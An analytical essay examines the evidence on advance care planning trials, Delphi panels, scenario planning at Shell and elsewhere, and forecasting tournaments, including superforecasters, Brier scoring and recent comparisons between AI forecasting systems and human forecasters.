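Many researchers agreed that forms were not enough, and changed their aim. *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* (McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024) traces the change to a 2010 call to focus on preparing patients and families for decisions. In 2017, an international panel of more than 50 experts defined "advance care planning" as a process of understanding and sharing one's values, goals and preferences for medical care. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays doctors for these conversations if they last at least 16 minutes.

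Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), three palliative care specialists, concluded in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that the new version had failed too. They relied on a review of 80 earlier reviews, another of 62 recent high-quality articles, and five large randomised trials. The trials ranged in size from 282 heart patients to 12,479 nursing home residents. None found a meaningful difference in patients' use of health care, their quality of life, or whether their treatment matched their goals.

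Morrison and colleagues thought advance care planning depended on too many steps; they counted eight. They wanted people to name a trusted surrogate in advance and doctors to get better at helping patients and surrogates make real decisions as they arise. They also worried about harm, noting that some overwhelmed hospitals followed written documents during the COVID-19 pandemic instead of talking to the patient or surrogate. They nevertheless described the history of advance care planning as "the story of science working", because researchers had tested a plausible idea and found that it did not do what they hoped.

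### Did the trials measure the wrong thing?

Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues (2020) had already defended advance care planning against an earlier editorial by Morrison, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*. They argued that even a good plan can do little in a system where hospitals keep treating patients until no options remain, and where insurers often pay hospitals more for doing more. This may be true, but patients still have to use those hospitals.

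McMahan and colleagues make a stronger case, arguing that researchers cannot reliably tell from old medical records whether treatment matched a patient's goals, and that patients care a lot about sparing their families the burden of deciding. The trials look much better on that outcome, since planning reduced surrogates' anxiety, depression, grief or similar distress in almost all cases. McMahan was also the lead author of the 62-article review that Morrison and colleagues cite as evidence of failure. He and his colleagues describe its results as largely positive, because it covered many outcomes besides matched treatment.

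Relief for families is a real benefit, and Fagerlin and Schneider were too quick to dismiss it in 2004 as false confidence. A widow who is less tormented by her decision is better off, even if the decision was no more accurate. Some of the other successes are less impressive, since it is unsurprising that a programme encouraging people to plan makes them feel readier to do so.

The change of outcome is another reason for caution. In 2018 an expert panel rated care that matches the patient's goals as the most important outcome. After disappointing results, McMahan and colleagues now call it problematic as the ultimate measure. They may be right about the measurement, but because the field changed its main outcome after seeing the results, it needs new trials that name the outcome beforehand.

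Researchers have not made it easy to tell whether advance care planning works. *What Do Older Adults with Frailty and Their Caregivers Want* cites a review that found 202 patient-reported measures in 74 studies of planning. The reviewers examined 86 in detail, and only 15 of those had appeared in more than one study. *Improving Advance Care Planning for People with Parkinson's*, from June 2026, attributes the weak trial results to the limits of what researchers can measure rather than to a lack of benefit. Unless researchers specify what result would count against planning, that explanation could be used to excuse any failure.

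### Trials since the dispute

The most worrying result comes from *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 64,915 older patients at 51 American primary care practices. Practices were randomly assigned either to carry on as usual or to send patients planning materials and offer them a conversation with a trained facilitator. Among patients who started without a recorded preference, 12.0 per cent of the planning group had one after a year, compared with 6.6 per cent of the controls. But among seriously ill patients who died, 28.8 per cent of the planning group received potentially burdensome care, such as a ventilator or feeding tube, compared with 20.9 per cent of the controls.

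The conversations probably did not cause the whole gap of nearly 8 points. Only 4.6 per cent of patients had one, so the conversations could explain at most 4.6 points unless the patients who died were much more likely to have had one. The patients who died in the planning group also came from poorer areas, and the analysis did not adjust for that. Nobody knows how many of them wanted the treatment. Still, the trial does not support the idea that more paperwork leads to gentler deaths.

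Hickman, Stump and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial*, tested a planning programme in American nursing homes. The main outcome was the rate of hospital transfers among residents with dementia. It was 9 per cent lower in homes with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from a 21 per cent reduction to a 5 per cent increase. Staff had held planning conversations with only 21 per cent of these residents. Hickman defends planning, and to her credit she tested it on an outcome that planners can't exaggerate.

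At least one recent result is positive. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of advance care planning in hospitalized older adults*, reviewed 11 studies of patients with chronic heart failure and found that planning made patients more likely to choose and receive hospice care. This suggests that planning may work better for people with a known illness and a specific choice to make.

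### What the field learned, and what it kept

On the five questions, this case does better than research review boards. Counts of hospital transfers and days in intensive care provide outside tests, although no such test can show what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Independent teams have repeatedly found that relatives correctly guess a patient's wishes about 70 per cent of the time, and that planning has little clear effect on treatment. Some later work depends on these results. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* examines proposals to predict patients' wishes with algorithms, which would be much less useful if relatives already predicted those wishes well.

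Knowledge did accumulate, mostly through negative results. Researchers learned that a signed advance directive rarely changes treatment and that a few extra conversations don't reliably change it either. They also learned that preparing the family seems to help the family. SUPPORT's negative findings helped palliative care become a medical specialty, according to *Preferences for active and aggressive intervention among patients with advanced cancer*. The 2021 argument came 26 years after SUPPORT, and both sides now agree on preparing surrogates.

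Researchers stopped treating the form as a complete solution, but health systems have mostly kept promoting planning. The 1990 Act made directives a standard part of American hospital admission without good evidence that they worked, and payment has since spread planning elsewhere. Since 2018, German nursing homes have been able to bill health insurers for it. In a 2023 survey reported in *To bill or not to bill*, 96 per cent of homes with approval to bill offered planning, compared with 36 per cent of homes that had no approval and did not intend to seek it. Some of that gap must exist because homes already keen on planning were more likely to seek approval. In January 2026, *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada*, an article for cancer nurses, still listed care that better matches patients' priorities among the proven benefits of planning, although the large trials had failed to find this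 benefit.

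## Futures studies: expert panels and scenarios

Anyone checking a 1964 forecast about the year 2000 had to wait until 2000, long after the people who paid for the forecast had made their decisions. By comparison, doctors can find out within a few years whether advance directives change patients' care.

Two well-known methods in futures studies are Delphi and scenario planning. In Delphi, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times, seeing a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. In scenario planning, managers work through several different futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Delphi has done fairly well in short experiments and less well over decades. Scenario planning has been tested less, and some futurists say that accuracy is the wrong thing to test.

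### RAND, Paris and Shell

*The Delphi Method* (Gordon 2016) recounts that, early in Delphi's history, RAND researchers combined the tips of horse-racing experts to see whether the result beat any single tipster. This was a very good outside test because they could check the answer within a day. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND then developed Delphi for questions about technology and war, where they might have to wait decades for an answer. They wanted to avoid the faults of committees, in which the loudest person can prevail over someone with a better argument and people hate to back down in front of colleagues.

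The French school was less interested in prediction. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre in Paris in 1957 for what he called *prospective*, and the writer Bertrand de Jouvenel started the Futuribles project soon afterwards with Ford Foundation money. Both men treated the future as something people partly choose. The two schools were in touch, and de Jouvenel served on one of RAND's panels.

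The corporate school grew out of RAND too. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, and planners at the oil company Shell adapted the idea to business.

### How a Delphi panel works

Here is a small invented example.

1. The organisers recruit five experts and don't tell them who else is on the panel. (Real panels usually have 15 to 35.)
2. They ask each expert when people will first land on Mars. The answers are 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2090, so the median is 2045.
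3. They send everyone the median and the range, and ask the experts with the earliest and latest dates for their reasons. The expert who said 2090 thinks robots can do the same work for less money.
4. They pass on the reasons without names, and everyone answers again. The new answers are 2038, 2042, 2045, 2055 and 2070.
5. After three or four rounds, they report the final median and how far apart the answers still are.

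Between the two rounds of answers, the range shrank from 55 years to 32, but the median stayed at 2045. The panel looks more certain, but its central forecast is no more or less accurate. If the landing happens in 2085, the most sceptical expert will also have replaced a good forecast with a worse one.

The first published Delphi study was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 experts, and 82 took part in six panels on subjects from population to weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. When a panel answered the same question more than once, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width.

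The panels' forecasts sometimes changed a lot between rounds. The science panel's median date for widely accepted drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that such shifts might have occurred because they had reworded some questions between rounds or because people had joined and left the panels.

They also found that the middle half of the answers usually spanned about as many years as the median expert expected to wait, even after the feedback. If the median expert expected something in 36 years, for example, the middle half of the answers usually ran from about 24 to 60 years ahead.

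### Does agreement make a panel more accurate?

The Delphi method was intended from the start to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*). But panellists can agree because they have learned something from each other or because they dislike being the odd one out.

RAND published a severe attack on its own Delphi method in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 publications on Delphi. He pointed out that only the first round collects independent opinions, because after that everyone knows what the others think. He also cited a study of home communication services in which the people who dropped out had been much more critical of the project than those who stayed. Some panels may therefore reach agreement partly because the dissenters leave.

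His most alarming example, from a magazine article, was a consultancy's use of Delphi to help the US health department set a safe level of asbestos fibres in workplace air. Only one member of the consultancy's health panel, Dr Selikoff, had no financial link to the asbestos industry. He asked why anyone needed to guess at the effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already measured them.

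Sackman and Delphi's supporters also disagreed about how closely separate panels match. In one comparison, two groups of experts predicted dates for the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.5 years. A supporter called this highly consistent, but Sackman replied that a margin of two standard deviations, or seven years either way, was poor for events less than 20 years off. A government planning a space programme could probably accept that margin, but a company deciding when to build a factory might not. The comparison only measures how closely the groups agreed, and both could have been wrong.

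Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using Delphi until experiments supported it, though he admitted he had not proved most of its results unreliable. His advice had little visible effect. In *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, Häder (1996) repeats an estimate of about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979, and Gordon puts the total since 1964 in the thousands.

Experiments supported Delphi better than Sackman allowed. In 1968, RAND researchers collected about 13,000 answers from 14 groups to questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Face-to-face discussion tended to make the groups less accurate. Anonymous feedback produced more accurate answers than discussion, and Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that accuracy rose over the rounds wherever researchers could check it.

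Sackman objected that estimating a figure from an almanac is nothing like forecasting. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had already tested groups on both. Disagreement within a group was a better guide to its accuracy on the predictions than on the almanac questions. Unprompted agreement may well be a sign of accuracy, then, but this doesn't show that organisers can make a group more accurate by showing its members the median answer.

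Later reviewers disagreed about Delphi's overall record. Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and thought that panels reached consensus mainly through pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, were more favourable. Compared with averaging the answers of people who never interact, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. It did not consistently outperform other structured methods.

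If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win 12 or more of 14 comparisons only about once in 150 tries. It would win five or more of six by luck about once in nine tries, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is weaker. These counts also don't show how large the wins were.

Rowe and Wright add that laboratory panels differ from the original idea, for example in their members' expertise and the feedback they get. They suspect that a properly run Delphi would do better than these versions, which is plausible but would need testing.

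### How the long-range forecasts turned out

Gordon later graded the 1964 study himself. His quick review lists 13 forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants, automatic translation and central data banks, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. The original report contains other misses. Its picture of 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and its picture of 2000 includes a universal language. The panel on population expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few.

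Some of the successes depend on generous grading. Gordon counts oral contraceptives, but American women had been able to get the pill since 1960. He also counts "more reliable weather forecasts", whereas the panel had predicted "reliable" ones, with a median date of 1975. Forecasts improved steadily, so a grader can choose almost any date as the point when they became reliable.

A panel can converge on the wrong answer. The automation panel, for example, estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third round, but only from 1984 to 2000 in the fourth. No computer could do this in 2000.

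Different graders can also reach different totals. The futurist Andy Hines regraded 100 forecasts from 1967 that had been made by other methods. Earlier reviewers had found that roughly 40 per cent came true by 2000. Hines put the figure at 49 per cent and thought another 25 per cent were close.

The largest body of evidence comes from Japan, where the government has run a Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, including those that came true only in part. The table gives the results roughly 20 years after each survey, from *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

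| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys normally looked 15 to 20 years ahead, so 20 years is a fair time to check their forecasts. Twenty years after the fifth survey, only one in ten of its topics had fully come true. But more topics come true as the years pass, so some of these forecasts were just too early.

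Panels of experts decided what counted as realised, so this is not quite an independent test. Deciding whether there is an HIV vaccine, which the fifth survey expected in 2003, takes little judgement, but deciding whether a topic has "partly" come true takes much more. The assessors also did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine.

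The predicted dates could be far too early or far too late. Shortly before scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, Japanese experts expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Yokoo explains that a median can hide the forecasts of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Predictions for drugs that stop cancer spreading have been too early, and experts have given a later date in each new survey.

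The checks do agree about which fields had the better forecasts. In Japan, forecasts about information technology came fully true more often than most, while those about transport and energy did badly. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* describes the same split in forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020. Later forecasters could use this pattern by being more sceptical about new engines than about new software. But the pattern may only reflect how fast computers happened to improve in those decades.

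None of these percentages shows whether a panel does better than a simple rule, such as assuming that every promising technology takes 25 years. Sackman gave an example of such a comparison from economics. From 1953 to 1963, experts' forecasts of American national output were wrong by an average of $10 billion. Forecasts that simply repeated the previous year's increase were wrong by an average of $12 billion, which is hardly worse. Similar comparisons for long-range technology forecasts would be much more useful than another hit rate.

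### Scenario planning at Shell

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the early 1970s, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). The planners began by separating what was bound to happen from what was uncertain. If heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for instance, there will be floods downstream within days. They then wrote a few consistent stories in which the uncertainties turned out differently, and asked managers what they would do in each.

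In 1972 Shell's planners showed managers one group of scenarios in which the oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose sharply. In another group, business carried on as usual, and the planners pointed out how many unlikely events that would require. From October 1973 the producers cut supply, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Wack believed that Shell's managers were better prepared for this than their rivals.

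The case made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence. It involves one company and one crisis, and the account comes from the person who ran the project. People also remember it largely because a scenario came true, even though the method supposedly doesn't predict.

Studies of many companies should be more informative. For *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) assessed in 2008 whether companies' foresight work was adequate for how complex and changeable their markets were, then looked at the companies' performance in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as fast.

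The seven-year gap is a strength, because success in 2015 cannot have caused good planning in 2008. But good managers probably do more foresight work and run more profitable companies. A firm that was already rich in 2008 could also afford both a foresight department and better products. The study covers foresight in general, which includes much more than scenarios.

Experiments can deal with this problem, though they usually measure judgements instead of profits. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) report field experiments in which using several scenarios did not make professionals more or less confident overall. The professionals became keener on an investment when it did well in the scenario they had just considered, and less keen when it did badly. This is sensible up to a point, but it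 means whoever chooses the scenarios can influence the decision.

### The 2021 dispute about theory

Futures researchers have argued about why they have so little evidence of this kind. In *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, Fergnani and Chermack (2021) argue that the field's own norms and beliefs discourage scientific theory about how foresight works in organisations, and that this has kept the field out of mainstream social science. One such theory might be that writing scenarios makes managers less overconfident, so they keep more options open, and their companies therefore suffer less in a crisis. Researchers could test each step separately, and if one failed, they would know what to change.

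The article drew ten published commentaries. Cairns (2021), in *Resistance to hegemony in theorising scenario methods*, rejected the idea that everyone should accept one standard of theory. This is reasonable when, for example, a town uses scenarios to discuss what sort of place it wants to be, because management science has no special authority over that discussion. But a consultant who tells a company that scenarios will improve its decisions is making a factual claim, and the company is entitled to evidence.

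Other commentators accepted more of the argument. Salo (2021) accepted the need for theory in the title *Developing the needed scientific theory will not be easy*. Schoemaker (2021) added qualifications in *Theory development in foresight research*. Münch and von der Gracht contributed data on publications and citations, which can show whether futures researchers draw on theory but not whether the resulting advice is good.

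In *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method) is necessary*, Hodgkinson (2021) agreed with Fergnani and Chermack about the problem but doubted that their remedies would go far enough. He had once given a keynote encouraging practitioners to use social science to find out which of their tools worked, and a well-known practitioner's reaction shocked him and much of the audience. He thinks part of the difficulty is that clients treat foresight experts as gurus and seldom question their methods. Similar appeals have achieved little in neighbouring fields, so he would rather researchers and practitioners design and improve the tools together, as engineers do.

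His account of the incentives is convincing. A famous consultant has little to gain from a trial, because clients are already paying and a bad result could drive them away.

### What would count against scenarios?

Many futurists would say that accuracy is the wrong standard for judging forecasts. Hines (2009) writes in *How accurate are your forecasts* that when clients ask about their track record, futurists often respond at first by changing the subject. On this view, forecasts are "tools for stimulating thinking about the future", and trying to get the future right is futile. Hines has nevertheless kept looking for old forecasts to grade.

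Gordon and Helmer defended expert panels in a 1964 report, before the criticism appeared. They distinguished forecasting, by which they meant mapping possible futures, from predicting a single future, though the same report gave median dates for dozens of inventions. They also argued that governments plan decades ahead whether or not anyone can see that far, so it is better to collect experts' guesses carefully than carelessly. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't show that their answers deserve much weight.

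If scenarios are meant to widen people's thinking, researchers can test whether they do. Suppose 60 company planning teams take part. Half of them, chosen at random, write scenarios, and the rest spend the same time on their usual planning. Every team then lists the events that could upset its plans, and gives a range that it is 90 per cent sure will contain the company's sales in two years' time. (Forecasting tournaments score individual predictions in a similar spirit.)

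After two years, the researchers look up what happened. If the scenario teams had listed no more of the events that hurt their companies than the ordinary teams had, the claim has failed in the sense that matters most to a company. The researchers also check how often each group's sales ranges contained the true figure. If the ordinary teams' ranges did so 60 per cent of the time and the scenario teams' ranges 85 per cent, scenarios made people more realistic about their own ignorance. If both groups scored 60 per cent and the scenario teams' ranges were wider, scenarios only made their forecasts vaguer.

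Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues made a general case for such research in *The Value of Experiments in Futures and Foresight Science* (2023), and Salo replied with a commentary on its boundaries. A trial with real companies would be harder to run than one with students, since scenario projects can take months of senior managers' time. But companies already pay for these projects, so most of the extra cost would come from finding a control group and keeping records.

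## Forecasting tournaments: predictions that are scored

Forecasting tournaments avoid the long waits and vague claims that make Delphi panels and scenarios hard to check. Participants give probabilities for events that will either happen or not within months, and organizers score every answer against the outcome. This offshoot of futures studies has therefore had far more outside tests than Delphi panels or scenarios, though nearly all of those tests involve short-term questions with clear answers.

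### The Brier score and calibration

Many tournaments use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. Each possible answer counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of somebody who says an event is 90 per cent likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way.

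Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.42 on average, while one who exaggerates to 90 per cent will average 0.50, no better than someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A good forecaster also needs what statisticians call resolution, which means giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, somebody who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

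### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether a country's public spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, and Tetlock later compared their forecasts with what happened.

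Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* recounts that experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, even in their own specialities. Tetlock found that people who drew on many ideas predicted better than people who explained everything with one big theory, but the models beat both groups. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* calls it too strong to conclude, as many readers did, that experts are useless at prediction, and adds that experts can also be valuable for their explanations. For example, geologists are bad at predicting when the next earthquake will happen, but an engineer still needs one to help design a building that can survive it.

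### The IARPA tournament

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted to know whether anyone could forecast more accurately. From 2011 it paid five university-based teams to forecast the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Each team could choose its own forecasters and its own way of combining their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The tournament ended in 2015.

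Mellers and her colleagues ran experiments inside the tournament to test which of the project's methods worked, since a win alone would not have shown this. They randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others discussed the questions online in teams. At the end of the first year, the researchers picked the top 2 per cent of forecasters, 60 people, called them "superforecasters" and put them in five elite teams.

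The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. It includes only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
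| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8 per cent and teamwork cut it by 18 per cent. Trained teams did 28 per cent better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters did 51 per cent better. Forecasters chose their own questions, so these raw averages are rough, but training and teamwork still helped after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. The project repeated the training experiment in all four years, and training improved accuracy by 6 to 12 per cent each time, which is a lot for a course of an hour or less.

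In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of everyone else's forecasts, much like a Delphi panel without the reasons. They forecast better than people who couldn't see others' forecasts, but worse than teams who could argue and share news articles. Discussion had not helped RAND's groups in 1968, perhaps because they met face to face, while members of these teams talked online and each gave their own probabilities.

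### Were the superforecasters just lucky?

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the first-year winners stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If they had mostly been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average, just as people who toss long runs of heads one day do no better than anyone else the next. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast better.

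This is good evidence of skill, but the size of the superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because it combines talent, effort and the benefit of elite teammates. All 60 went into elite teams, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone or in ordinary teams. They also tried much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating can't be the whole explanation, though, because they were already well ahead in the first week.

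In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) investigated why the project's methods helped. Bias is a consistent lean, such as always overestimating the chance of war. Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome, as when someone says 60 per cent on Monday and 75 on Tuesday without learning anything new. Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selection all worked largely by reducing noise. They had not expected this of training, which was designed to correct biases. The result depends on a statistical model that assumes forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise.

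### How much came from combining the forecasts?

The project combined individual forecasts before submitting them to IARPA, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to better forecasters. It then "extremised" the result by pushing it towards 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose five people each hold a different piece of evidence, and each says 70 per cent. Their average is 70, but somebody who had seen all five pieces would probably be more confident. One way to extremise is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. This would be a mistake if all five had relied on the same newspaper article.

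The formula used to combine people's forecasts can change which forecasting method is most accurate. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in prediction markets, where prices serve as probabilities, or to state their probabilities directly. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from teams whose stated probabilities the researchers combined with a weighting formula.

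This matters for the most famous claim about superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 per cent. A *Washington Post* columnist reported a similar claim in 2013. The main published evidence is a comparison by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than a prediction market for intelligence analysts.

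The consultancy Arb Research disputed the usual reading in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The project's figure came from its best formula for weighting and extremising forecasts, while the analysts' came from market prices. When the project's own volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The Institute for Progress puts the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

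Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* (Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler). It conceded that there were no data directly comparing superforecasters with analysts, because the formula that beat the analysts also drew on ordinary volunteers. It argued indirectly that a market of superforecasters did about as well as the same formula a year later. It also pointed out that the project was 35 to 72 per cent more accurate than the four rival teams.

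Arb is right that the famous figure compares two ways of combining forecasts as well as two groups of people. The rival teams are a better comparison because they could also use sophisticated formulas to combine forecasts, though the project may have had a better formula. The dispute doesn't affect the experiments on training and teamwork, because the researchers scored those forecasts individually, before anyone combined them.

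### What later programmes reused

Researchers have kept using the project's results. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) treats finding skilled individuals as a key feature of the project's approach and studies how well past performance and personal traits predict future accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British government platform where civil servants and intelligence staff make anonymous forecasts and see how accurate they were. American intelligence agencies paid for the research but have made very little use of such platforms in their own reports.

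If choosing forecasters by their track record didn't work, the people who hired them would notice, because forecasters who had only been lucky would keep doing worse than expected. The evidence since the tournament is mostly favourable but less rigorous. In the best study that Arb found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. That comparison covers only 16 races, all decided on the same day and influenced by many of the same national trends, and the company was evaluating its own forecasters.

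EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a much larger study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the predicted events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### AI systems join the competition

AI systems can enter these tournaments on the same terms as people. The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI explains that its questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. Some early claims that AI had caught up with people relied partly on questions that were already resolved, so a web search might have found the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* criticises these claims for not ruling this out.

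In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison was with a "frozen human baseline". The institute had already listed this caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company had also complained that questions generated from databases, such as future values of economic statistics, favour machines. Superforecasters still had a clear lead on questions taken from prediction markets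 in April, but by July Cassi's system was slightly ahead on those too.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found a different problem, which is that ForecastBench entrants could do well by copying the current market price they are given for each market question. By August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores therefore don't show that either adds much information beyond the market price.

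Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a more recent human baseline because its professionals compete against bots each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Selection mattered for bots too, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

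By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters on short questions, though a few people may still have been ahead. A common scoring rule let researchers establish this without agreeing on what judgement is or knowing how the companies' systems work. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best people. A year later, after seeing the recent results, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. He also thinks a single probability is often little use to someone making a decision, who needs to know what would make the event more or less likely.

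### The questions that matter most

Questions in the first two years of the IARPA tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days. One question, posed in September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent and lowered their forecasts over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Training would have looked harmful if this had been the only question, but those two years included 198 others.

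In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting and argument, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive written reasons. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse*.

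The Brier score can't settle this disagreement. If humanity survives, the superforecaster scores 0.00003 and the expert 0.0018, a tiny difference even though their probabilities of extinction differ eightfold. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. We also have only one century to observe. Over a hundred similar centuries, we could expect about three extinctions at the experts' rate and probably none at the superforecasters'.

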